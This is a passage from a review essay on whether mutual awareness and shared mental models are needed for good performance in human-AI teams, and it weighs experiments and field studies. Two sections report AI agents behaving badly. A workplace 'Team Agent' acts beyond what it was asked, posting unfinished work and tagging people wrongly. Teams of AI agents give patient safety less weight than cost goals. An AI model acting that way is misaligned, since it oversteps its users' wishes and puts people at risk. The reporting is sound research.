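*The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* (Mathieu, Goodwin and Heffner, 2000) tested one explanation of how shared models help. Fifty-six pairs of students flew missions in a PC flight-combat simulation. Each student separately rated how concepts about the task and the team were related, and the researchers calculated how similar the two partners' resulting networks were.

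Pairs with more similar models of either kind later worked together better and performed better. Similar models were associated with better performance only through better teamwork. If so, a searcher whose model matched the robot's would benefit only if the match changed what the two of them did, for instance by prompting her to ask about door 4. The study measured similarity without manipulating it, so it cannot rule out that some pairs were better at everything.

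Field studies have given mixed results. Lim and Klein (2006) describe the usual theory that team members with similar models can anticipate one another when there is little time to talk. Andrews and colleagues report that in Lim and Klein's study of 71 military combat teams, teams performed better when their members' models of the task and the team were more similar, and also when those models were more accurate.

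Smith-Jentsch, Mathieu and Kraiger (2005), in *Investigating linear and interactive effects of shared mental models on safety*, compared the shared models of 306 air traffic controllers with safety and efficiency records from 47 airports. Neither of the two kinds of shared model they measured significantly predicted safety or efficiency on its own. In combination they predicted both, with the effect of one kind depending on the level of the other. Controllers work under strict procedures, which may limit how much shared models affect their performance.

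### Sixty pairs and two training courses

Hoeft (2006), in *Investigating The Mechanisms That Drive Implicit Coordination In Teams*, manipulated sharedness to test whether it lets people coordinate without asking each other for things. Manipulating it gives better evidence about causes than a correlation would. Sixty pairs of students planned military reconnaissance, with one student drawing a route for an aircraft and the other for a ground vehicle. Each had information the other lacked, and they could communicate only by typed chat.

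In half the pairs, both partners took the same training course. In the other half, the partners took different courses that recommended conflicting strategies. For example, one course taught trainees to consider using both vehicles first, while the other taught them to consider using only one. Hoeft also told half the pairs that their training was the same and the other half that it was different, whether or not this was true. The experiment could therefore separate the effect of having a shared model from the effect of believing one has it.

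The different courses did produce different mental models. On a scale where a higher number means a larger difference, pairs with different training averaged 49 and pairs with the same training 37. But the expected benefits did not appear:

- Students who thought they had the same training did not volunteer significantly more information.
- Students who really had the same training did not make more use of what their partner volunteered, and they acknowledged it less often.

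The quality of the models mattered more. Hoeft scored each student on how well their answers followed the strategies in their own course, and divided the pairs by their average score. Pairs with better models averaged 30 on a measure of the amount and importance of the information they exchanged, compared with 22 for the other pairs (η² = 0.12).

In this experiment, two students could both score high on model quality without their models agreeing, because each could learn a different course well. The result is consistent with a searcher knowing her own job well enough to recognise which facts are useful to a teammate, even one who thinks about the job differently. However, Hoeft measured quality without manipulating it, so more able or more diligent students may have had both better models and better conversations.

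Pairs of students also exchanged more useful information when they were wrong about whether they had the same training, whichever way they were wrong. Hoeft had not predicted this result, and confirming it would take another experiment.

The test had weaknesses. Most students assumed they had a lot in common with their partner even when Hoeft told them their training differed, which made the effect of that belief hard to detect. They also spent only about 15 to 20 minutes on each planning task and volunteered fewer than five pieces of information per task on average. Sharedness might matter more under pressure or over a longer time. Still, the experiment successfully manipulated sharedness and found none of the predicted benefits, a result that a review counting only correlations would leave out.

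### The synthetic pilot

Mustafa Demir, Nathan McNeese, Nancy Cooke and colleagues studied teams that operated a simulated remotely piloted aircraft. A navigator planned the route, a pilot flew the aircraft and a photographer took pictures of targets. They communicated by text. In one experiment, ten teams had a software agent as the pilot, ten had an ordinary participant, and ten had an experimenter trained to coordinate well.

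Teams with the software pilot got overall scores similar to those of teams with an ordinary participant, but photographed targets less efficiently. Teams with the trained experimenter did best. Teams with the software pilot also volunteered less information than the all-human teams. Volunteering information was associated with better team awareness and performance.

The researchers varied who the pilot was and only correlated awareness with performance. The software pilot differed from a person in many ways besides its awareness, including how well it handled language. They also measured team awareness by how teams coped with unexpected obstacles, which is close to measuring performance. The clearest finding is that the trained experimenter improved results by asking for and passing on information at the right moments. This shows that good communication helps, but not whether anybody's model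 of a teammate had to become more accurate first.

Gao and colleagues cite this group's work to support the claim that human-AI teams can outperform human or machine teams, and to warn that such teams can have problems with awareness.

### Robots that share what they know

Gervits, Thurston and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Genuine Robot Teammates*, manipulated shared knowledge using the framework that Scheutz, DeLoach and Adams designed. Each participant stood in a virtual-reality spacecraft and marked rocks and radiation zones on a map as a rover on Mars announced them. Meanwhile, fuel tubes in the spacecraft's three wings kept getting damaged, and the participant had to switch off each damaged tube so that one of two robots could repair it.

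The robots chose their own work but obeyed spoken orders. In one condition they shared a store of knowledge, so each always knew where the other was and which tubes it had repaired. In the other, each robot had its own store and learned about the other robot only if the participant passed the information on. The robots used the same rules for choosing work in both conditions. Thirteen people took part in each condition.

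| | Shared knowledge | Separate knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Team score (duration × map accuracy) | 9.5 | 5.6 |
| Duration of the task | 689 seconds | 516 seconds |
| Landmarks placed correctly | 81% | 63% |
| Damaged tubes repaired | 54% | 35% |

The task ended early if the team neglected the tubes, so a longer task was better. The difference in score was large (η² = 0.30) and statistically significant. Robots with separate knowledge were more likely to end up in the same wing, or to spend about 30 seconds driving to a wing the other had just dealt with. Participants could have prevented this with frequent updates but were generally too busy to give them.

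The researchers assigned people to the conditions at random, so this is good evidence that shared knowledge caused the improvement. But the two robots shared this knowledge with each other. The implemented system did not represent the participant's knowledge or goals, and participants rated their own awareness and workload about the same in both conditions. In the corridor example, the second robot would know that the first robot was stuck at door 4, while the searcher would still think the first robot was in room 5.

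Andrews and colleagues make a similar criticism. The experiment compared two robot designs without measuring what the participants knew, so it could not show whether humans and robots shared a mental model. It also could not show how much of the framework was necessary, since two robots that only told each other where they were and which repairs they had finished might have done just as well.

The sample was also small, and the study excluded 10 of the original 36 participants. Two had technical problems, and the researchers judged that the other eight had not followed instructions because their task ended within a minute of the shortest possible time or they placed no landmarks correctly. Excluding people partly for poor results can distort a comparison if one condition loses more of them than the other.

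### When agreeing with the AI is a mistake

*Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* varied what people knew about the situation and measured how often they agreed with an AI. Participants decided whether a probe should attempt a landing on Mars. Some saw only charts of the proposed flight path. Others first saw the satellite positions, the weather and the probe's angle of entry into the atmosphere, all of which the AI also used. Everyone made a decision, saw the AI's recommendation and decided again.

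The researchers measured shared situation awareness by how often participants agreed with the AI before seeing its recommendation, which they call a crude measure. In the first experiment, with 90 people, the AI was always right. Participants without the background information agreed with it in about 60 to 85 per cent of cases, and those who had it in about 80 to 95 per cent. After the recommendation, agreement was around 90 per cent in every group, as participants who understood less did about as well by following the AI.

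The second experiment had another 90 people, and the AI was right in only six of ten cases. A person who judged every case correctly would agree with the AI 60 per cent of the time, and any further agreement would be a shared mistake. Background information made no significant difference to how often people initially agreed with the AI. It did make them significantly less likely to end up agreeing with the AI when it was wrong, although even the best-informed group did so in roughly 40 per cent of those cases.

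Knowing more about the situation helped most when the AI was unreliable. But the manipulation gave people facts about the landing, not about the AI. They may have made better decisions because they understood the weather, without having a better model of their teammate.

### Varying the teammate model itself

The most direct test would change only what one teammate knows about the other. The experiments with language-model agents that came closest to this had mixed results. Mangalindan and colleagues' robot arm and the DPMT cooking agent did better on average when they reasoned about their partner, but the robot arm was tested with only five people, and the cooking agent with partners who followed a fixed strategy. In the 2024 experiment on mutual theory of mind, such reasoning made no significant difference to team performance.

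The evidence is stronger that improving the person's model of the AI helps performance. In an experiment by Mercado and colleagues, people made better decisions when an AI planner displayed the reasons for its recommendations and how uncertain they were. But the experiment varied only what people could learn about the planner and did not measure their mental models of it.

In a 2018 study of people working with virtual characters, Hanna and Richards found that shared understanding was associated with better team performance. However, they relied on people's own ratings of how much understanding they shared with the character, and people whose team has just done well may be inclined to give a high rating.

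### Where the prerequisite claim comes from

Gao and colleagues base their claim that mutual awareness is a prerequisite for good performance on two literature reviews, neither of which establishes it for human-AI teams.

Sycara and Sukthankar wrote in 2006 that there was relatively little research on human-agent teams, and that how teammates form joint goals, monitor progress and make themselves understood to each other was "still unexplored". Some earlier work had proposed kinds of shared knowledge that would help, but these proposals are not evidence that such knowledge improves performance. Carraway and colleagues cite the same review for the more limited point that people's unspoken coordination relies partly on shared mental models, and that a team with non-human members would need to make this coordination explicit. This is advice for designers on replacing something people do naturally,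 and it does not show how badly a team would perform without it.

Andrews and colleagues conclude that shared mental models improve performance in human teams, but they find less support for this claim in human-AI teams. For human-AI teams, they say that good measures are lacking, that it remains unclear how shared models differ, and that no version of the idea had yet been "supported with a quantitative link to improved team performance". They already knew of the experiment by Gervits and colleagues, but did not count it because it had not measured a model shared between people and robots.

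The National Academies' *Situation Awareness in Human-AI Teams* (2022), a chapter of their review for the US military, takes a similar position. It cites a meta-analysis by Endsley that found 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance, and four other studies in which shared awareness predicted team performance. These counts leave out any studies that found no such relationship. The chapter also lists two questions for future research that would already be answered if the prerequisite claim were established: how much shared awareness people need when they work with an AI, and whether an AI performs better when it is aware of the human's state.

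Even in human teams, the evidence supports only the claim that better shared knowledge makes good performance more likely, not that it is a prerequisite. With a correlation of 0.35, about 39 of every 100 teams with below-average cognition would still perform above average. These teams still know something about their members, so some minimum may be necessary. To find it, an experimenter would have to hold each member's information about the task constant and remove what members know about one another piece by piece until the team could no longer do its job.

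## Whether teams can do without mutual awareness

Nobody has run that experiment, but several research groups have reasons to expect that a team could lose much of what its members know about one another and still do its job. They think other things can replace that knowledge, such as the right messages, practised habits of interaction, training with many partners, or a person who stays in charge.

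### Distributed situation awareness

In 2006, Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and colleagues proposed treating situation awareness as a property of a whole system of people and devices. As Gao and colleagues explain the theory, members have different goals and tasks, so each needs a different view of the situation. These views have to be compatible, meaning that they fit together when members exchange information, but they do not have to be the same.

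For example, the searcher has to deal with the jam at door 4, while the robot has to wait because of it. She can act on a message about the jam without seeing the robot's map of gas readings. Sending her the whole map might even harm the team by distracting her from the ceiling.

Researchers have looked for such differences in working teams. *Is it really better to share?* represents awareness as a network of linked concepts, such as "robot", "waits at" and "door 4", and uses case studies to show that members of the same team are aware of different parts of the situation. In *Distributed situation awareness in an Airborne Warning and Control System*, Stewart, Stanton and colleagues applied the theory to the people and equipment aboard a military radar aircraft. These studies show that real teams can function with different views, but they don't show that the teams would do worse if their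 views were more alike.

In a thesis on distributed situation awareness, Sorensen found that it correlated strongly with good task performance. The more effective teams communicated a great deal, and in a different pattern from the less effective teams. As with shared mental models, the correlation does not establish which causes which.

Endsley answers that shared awareness has always meant agreement on what the members' roles have in common, not total overlap. Suppose the searcher needs to know 12 things about the search and the robot needs to know 10, and four of these are the same. Of the 18 things to know in total, the two need to agree on just those four to have perfect shared awareness.

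The review *‘Situation awareness’ in midwifery practice* criticises diagrams for maternity teams that contain the mistake Stanton and colleagues object to. These diagrams imply that everyone will understand a situation the same way once they have shared their information. The review points out that Wright and Endsley distinguish complementary awareness from shared awareness.

The two sides disagree about whether a device can have awareness, and about whether people in different jobs ever understand even a shared fact in the same way. But both would have the robot report the jam. Teammate models also have a use under the theory of distributed awareness, because someone has to work out who needs which information. A designer can do this in advance with a fixed rule such as "report every jammed door", which needs no model of the searcher. But the robot will then make some unnecessary reports,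 and it won't report any problem the designer did not foresee.

### Interactive team cognition

*Interactive Team Cognition* (Cooke, Gorman, Myers and Duran, 2013) argues that team cognition is an activity rather than a body of knowledge, that it depends on context, and that researchers should measure it in the team as a whole. If this is right, researchers who freeze a simulation to ask each member what they believe are measuring the wrong thing.

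A researcher could instead follow how the team handles an unexpected event. In the corridor, the robot noticed the jam but told nobody, and nobody opened the door. Without asking what either member believed, the researcher can see from the record that the team failed because the robot didn't report the jam.

The best evidence for this view comes from research on training. In *Training Adaptive Teams* (2010), Gorman, Cooke and Amazeen had 26 three-person teams fly a simulated uninhabited aircraft. Some teams learned one another's jobs, a method meant to build shared knowledge. Others practised with disruptions, such as a broken communication link, that forced them to coordinate in new ways. The rest learned a standard procedure.

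Three of the missions then tested how the teams coped with new situations. Teams that had practised with disruptions did best in two of them. Learning one another's jobs increased shared knowledge about teamwork, but the teams trained this way did best in only one. The teams that had learned a procedure adapted least well.

This is evidence that varied practice can help more than shared knowledge, although teams with more shared knowledge also had an advantage over those that only knew a procedure. What members know may still matter, because practice with a broken link may teach them what their teammates need and who else can supply it. The researchers' questions might not have covered that knowledge.

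There is also the practical objection that engineers build the machine that takes part in an interaction, not the interaction itself. To fix the missing message at door 4, an engineer has to change something in the robot, whether a rule, a trained habit or a model of the searcher. The engineer can see from the interaction that the robot should have called the searcher, but not which of these changes would work best.

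### Learning to coordinate without a teammate model

Reinforcement learning trains an AI by trial and error, rewarding actions that lead to good results. It produces a *policy*, which chooses an action in each situation. A policy can learn to work with others even if its designer gives it no place to store a teammate's beliefs or intentions.

In self-play, an AI practises with copies of itself. This can produce excellent teamwork between the copies, but they may rely on habits that others don't share. Suppose two robots have to split up between rooms 5 and 6, and they learn that whichever arrives second takes room 5. They will never pick the same room as each other, but either robot would always pick the same room as a person with the opposite habit. If people were evenly divided between the two habits, each robot would split up successfully with only half of them.

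Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, found that self-play agents in Overcooked worked much better with copies of themselves than with people. The robot arm policy had the same problem, working well with its own copy but not with students.

Training with varied partners reduces this problem. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse and colleagues (2021) trained a set of self-play agents separately, so that the agents developed different habits, and kept earlier, less skilled versions of each. They then trained a new agent to work with all of them. The new agent scored higher with people than a self-play agent did, and people preferred it, although its training involved no people or recordings of people.

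Such an agent may still have a model of its partner that nobody designed. Suppose half of the robot's training partners choose the nearer room 90 per cent of the time, and the other half choose it 20 per cent of the time. If a new partner chooses the nearer room once, the probability that this partner is of the first kind is

`0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.82`

After a second such choice, it is 0.95. A policy that can remember earlier moves will earn more if it acts as though it tracks this number. If it learns to do so, it has an implicit model of its partner's habits.

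Researchers could look for this model with probes, as they did for beliefs in language models, and then alter it to see whether the agent's choices change. But a model of a partner's habits need not include the partner's beliefs. In the usual version of Overcooked, everyone can see the whole kitchen, so training never rewards an agent for distinguishing what is true from what its partner thinks is true. A robot trained this way could learn that the searcher prefers nearby rooms and still not take into account that she doesn't know about door 4.

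### An AI that slows down

In *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task*, Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez tested whether an AI can become a better partner without changing its policy. They trained an Overcooked agent by self-play and paired it with people in two studies. In one study, a fast agent acted on every frame of the game. In the other, a slow agent with the same policy acted at intervals taken from recordings of human pairs. The analysis covered 91 people who played with the fast agent, 85 who played with the slow one, and 62 all-human pairs.

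| | Fast agent | Agent at human pace |
|---|---|---|
| Soups delivered by human-AI pairs, as a share of what the better of all-human and all-AI pairs delivered | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| Balance of work within the pair (higher is more even) | 1.27 | 1.39 |
| Division of work | People did more of everything | The agent did more with onions, people more with plates and deliveries |

The rise from 0.13 to 0.75 exaggerates the improvement because the standard of comparison fell. Pairs of fast agents had set a very high standard by delivering more soup than human pairs, and slowing the agents removed that lead. Roessling and colleagues conclude that matching speeds did not improve the team's total performance, and human-AI pairs still delivered less than human pairs.

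The division of work became clearer even though the agent's policy stayed the same, so the agent cannot have gained a better model of its partner. People may have found it easier to see what a slower agent was doing and fit in with it. Or the slower pace may have suited the agent, since all its training partners had acted as often as it did. In either case, a designer can sometimes improve coordination by changing the timing, which is much simpler than building a teammate model. But Roessling and colleagues first had to measure how fast people play, so some knowledge about the human partner did go into the system.

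### Tools and teammates

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman rejects the idea of an AI teammate. In *Human-Centered AI* (2022), he argues that copying human teamwork distracts designers from what computers do well and blurs responsibility for the results. He recommends highly automated tools that people still control. On this view, the search robot should have a control panel that shows "blocked at door 4" and lets the searcher send it elsewhere. She would need to understand the robot, but the awareness would not have to be mutual.

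Many experiments on human-AI "teams" already fit this description. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hughes and Habli examined 53 experiments and found that nearly half of the research on AI teammates studied something closer to an assistant. In those studies, one person worked with one AI, the two took turns, and the person always started the exchange.

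RC Trust's *Tool or Team-Mate?*, presented at the BritCHI conference in November 2026, argues that the choice between "tool" and "teammate" combines three separate questions: what the system does, what role people should allow it to have, and how people experience it. The search robot chooses its own rooms, as a teammate would, but the commander has to answer for the mistake if it misses a survivor. The searcher may thank it over the radio whatever its official role is. The paper offers concepts rather than experimental results, but it identifies a weakness in the tool view, which is that calling a system a tool does not stop people from expecting it to behave like a colleague.

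### The Cybernetic Teammate

Some people gain a lot from an AI that has little information about them. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble to work alone or in pairs, with or without a GPT-4 chat tool. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. The participants spent a day developing product ideas for their own business units.

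Experts then rated the quality of each proposal without knowing how it had been produced. The table gives the average difference in quality, in standard deviations, from proposals by people who worked alone without AI.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 (baseline) | +0.37 |
| Two people | +0.24 | +0.39 |

One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. AI also supplied some of what a colleague from the other department would have contributed. Without AI, technical staff who worked alone suggested more technical ideas and commercial staff suggested more commercial ones, but this difference disappeared among those who used AI.

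The chat tool had no record of what its users were good at or how tired they were, beyond what they typed. It probably did not need one, because users decided when it worked, could read everything it wrote, and could discard what they did not want. The search robot, by contrast, acts out of sight, and a mistake about where it is can waste ten minutes.

People who used AI were worse at judging their own ideas. Participants wrote five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about 50 per cent of the time, and pairs with AI about 37 per cent. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that the AI may have agreed with people too readily, or that people may have thought less deeply about ideas they had not developed alone. They also note that participants may not have used the AI to choose. People who used AI had better ideas to choose from, so their final proposals were still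 better on average.

The experiment shows that people can benefit from an AI that lacks a detailed model of them, but the researchers did not measure what participants understood about the AI, so the results do not show that people can do without a model of it. The researchers leave open how people's "theories of the AI mind" form and whether these match what the AI can do. They tested AI systems from 2024 in a single day of remote work, mostly between people who did not know each other.

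### An agent in the team chat

Qadri and colleagues studied an agent that, unlike the chat tool, did not wait for instructions. Over five months, more than 20 teams at a large technology company used "Team Agent", which could read their chats and documents, file software bugs, arrange meetings and contact people privately. The researchers interviewed 17 users from 11 teams in June and July 2026.

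Some users called the agent a lifesaver, while others ignored it or had to fix problems it caused. Many of its mistakes involved facts about people that a human colleague would probably have known.

| What the agent did | What it failed to take into account |
|---|---|
| Posted a link to an unfinished poster in the team chat | The author did not want anyone to see it yet |
| Tagged a vice-president in 16 software bugs | Fixing bugs was not the vice-president's job |
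| Offered to set up a meeting during a lively debate | The participants were happy to continue in the chat |
| Reacted to messages from people who needed help | Others would assume that somebody was dealing with the problem |

Colleagues took the agent's reaction to mean that help was coming, just as the searcher in the corridor had taken the robot's silence to mean that it had moved on. Neither the colleagues nor the agent helped the person who had asked.

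A supporter of the tool view could fix several of these problems without a teammate model. Software could keep the agent out of drafts, clearly mark its reactions as automatic, or make it wait for a request. Qadri and colleagues recommend separate permissions and visual markers for agents, and an easy way to undo their actions. They also suggest giving an agent more freedom only as the team comes to trust it.

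But making the agent wait for requests would remove some of its benefits. One participant said the agent had found a fault in a way that probably no human would have tried. Qadri and colleagues conclude that the agent's freedom to act without a request led to both its greatest successes and its worst failures. An agent with that freedom has to judge when its help is welcome, which requires knowing something about the people it works with.

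That knowledge also has drawbacks. To protect privacy, the developers prevented the agent from using private conversations in group chats. One user found this limiting, because a good project manager can act on private information without revealing it. Other users felt that the agent was watching them, and some moved sensitive discussions to chats it could not read. This reduces surveillance but also leaves the agent with less information about what the team is doing.

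The interviews show how these problems arise but not how common they are or how much they affected the teams' results. The researchers also deliberately chose people with both positive and negative opinions of the agent. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) similarly attributes the risks of AI agents at work less to faults in the models than to how people and agents communicate intentions, interpret outputs and share responsibility.

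### Naming someone responsible

If teams fail because their members know too little about one another's work, a shared chat should help. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested this and other remedies on teams of AI agents only. In one task, a manager and eight programmers built software to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis. The researchers asked for software that caught at least 95 per cent of cases and kept the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less.

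No team could meet both the safety goal and the savings goal. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95 per cent of cases meant treating at least 27 people. At $4,000 for each treatment and $500 for each discharge, the average cost would be at least (27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose which goal to favour, and teams generally gave less weight to safety than a single agent did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for a team than for a single agent.

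Srinivasan and colleagues estimated each arrangement's average improvement over the basic team across models. The last column shows the gain that remained after they adjusted for whether any agent had tested the whole program, found that it was missing patients and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Gain in cases caught (percentage points) | Gain that remained |
|---|---|---|
| A single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 3.9 |
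| Group chat | 12.5 (not significant) | 3.2 |
| One programmer named as safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| A written safety specification | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 12.0 |

Group chat helped somewhat with two of the models, but both group chat and having agents review one another's work were unreliable overall. Naming a safety lead worked better, though unevenly across models, and adding a written specification gave the most reliable results. In ordinary teams, agents tended to stay within their own part of the program and leave problems with the program as a whole to others, which Srinivasan and colleagues call *diffusion of responsibility*.

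The result suggests that giving members more opportunity to learn about one another may matter less than making it someone's job to act. In the corridor, the rescue commander could make the searcher responsible for confirming that all six rooms were clear before anyone left. Even if she still had the wrong idea about the robot, she would eventually find it at door 4, so the team would not miss a room. The team would still waste time, because she would find the robot late.

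Teams with a safety lead still need awareness. They did better largely because someone tested the whole program, noticed that patients were at risk and tried to fix the problem. Testing and noticing alone explain only about a third of the gain, but an agent has to notice a problem before it can fix it. This was awareness of the team's product rather than its members, and only the agent with the authority to act needed it, as the theory of distributed awareness would predict. The study tested only Claude models, and it measured how teams balanced two conflicting goals. In a second task, building a news recommender, diffusion of responsibility explained the gap less well. The findings may also not carry over to teams that include people, who could respond differently to a chat or a named lead.

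### Three meanings of "prerequisite"

Whether these cases count against Gao and colleagues depends on what they mean by calling mutual awareness a prerequisite for good performance. The claim could be true by definition, if acting together requires joint intentions, which include mutual belief. But others can choose a different definition. Richter and Schwabe (2025), for instance, argue that an AI can be a team member without humanlike shared understanding. No experiment could settle this disagreement, because the two sides can agree about everything that happens and differ only about what to call it.

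The claim could also be a causal one, that a team cannot perform well without mutual awareness. A single counterexample would then refute it. One good candidate is the professionals at Procter & Gamble, who improved their work by using an AI that had almost no model of them. Another is the pairs of fast Overcooked agents, which delivered more soup than human pairs even though no designer had given them a model of a teammate.

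One could reply that the Overcooked agents had an implicit model, or that the professionals and the chat tool were not a real team. Either reply might be right, but each weakens the claim. If any policy that responds well to a partner counts as having a model, good coordination will always come with "awareness", and the claim is again true by definition. The same happens if a successful pair counts as a team only when both members have awareness. To avoid this, a defender would have to define "model" and "team" in advance, and then look for pairs that succeed without such a model.

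A more modest version is that mutual awareness helps under certain conditions. It should help most when members depend on one another, when the situation is new enough that routines do not cover it, and when they can communicate little. Simple arithmetic shows how these conditions combine:

`expected loss = handovers × chance of a wrong belief × chance that nothing corrects it × minutes lost each time`

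A *handover* here is any point where one member needs the other to do something. The table shows how much time the searcher and the robot would lose without good models of each other, assuming each uncorrected mistake takes 10 minutes.

| Situation | Handovers | Wrong belief | Not corrected | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dusty corridor with unfamiliar damage | 3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 7.2 minutes |
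| No jammed doors, so each works alone | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Familiar building and a practised routine | 3 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 1.2 minutes |
| Clear air, so each can see the other | 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 minutes |

Perfect teammate models could save up to 7.2 minutes in the dusty corridor but only about a minute in the familiar building or in clear air. Changing any one condition removes most of the benefit, which may be why studies of different tasks reach such different results.

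The evidence for each condition is suggestive rather than strong. The product developers depended little on what their AI knew about them. When Gorman, Cooke and Amazeen gave teams new situations, those that had learned only a procedure did worst. On communication, *Multiteam Systems Handling Time-Sensitive Targets* compared military targeting cells whose members worked either together or in separate places. Members in both arrangements were about equally aware of what was happening and what it meant, but those in separate places were much worse at predicting what would happen next. The searcher may learn by radio that the robot is at door 4 and still be wrong about how long it will stay there.
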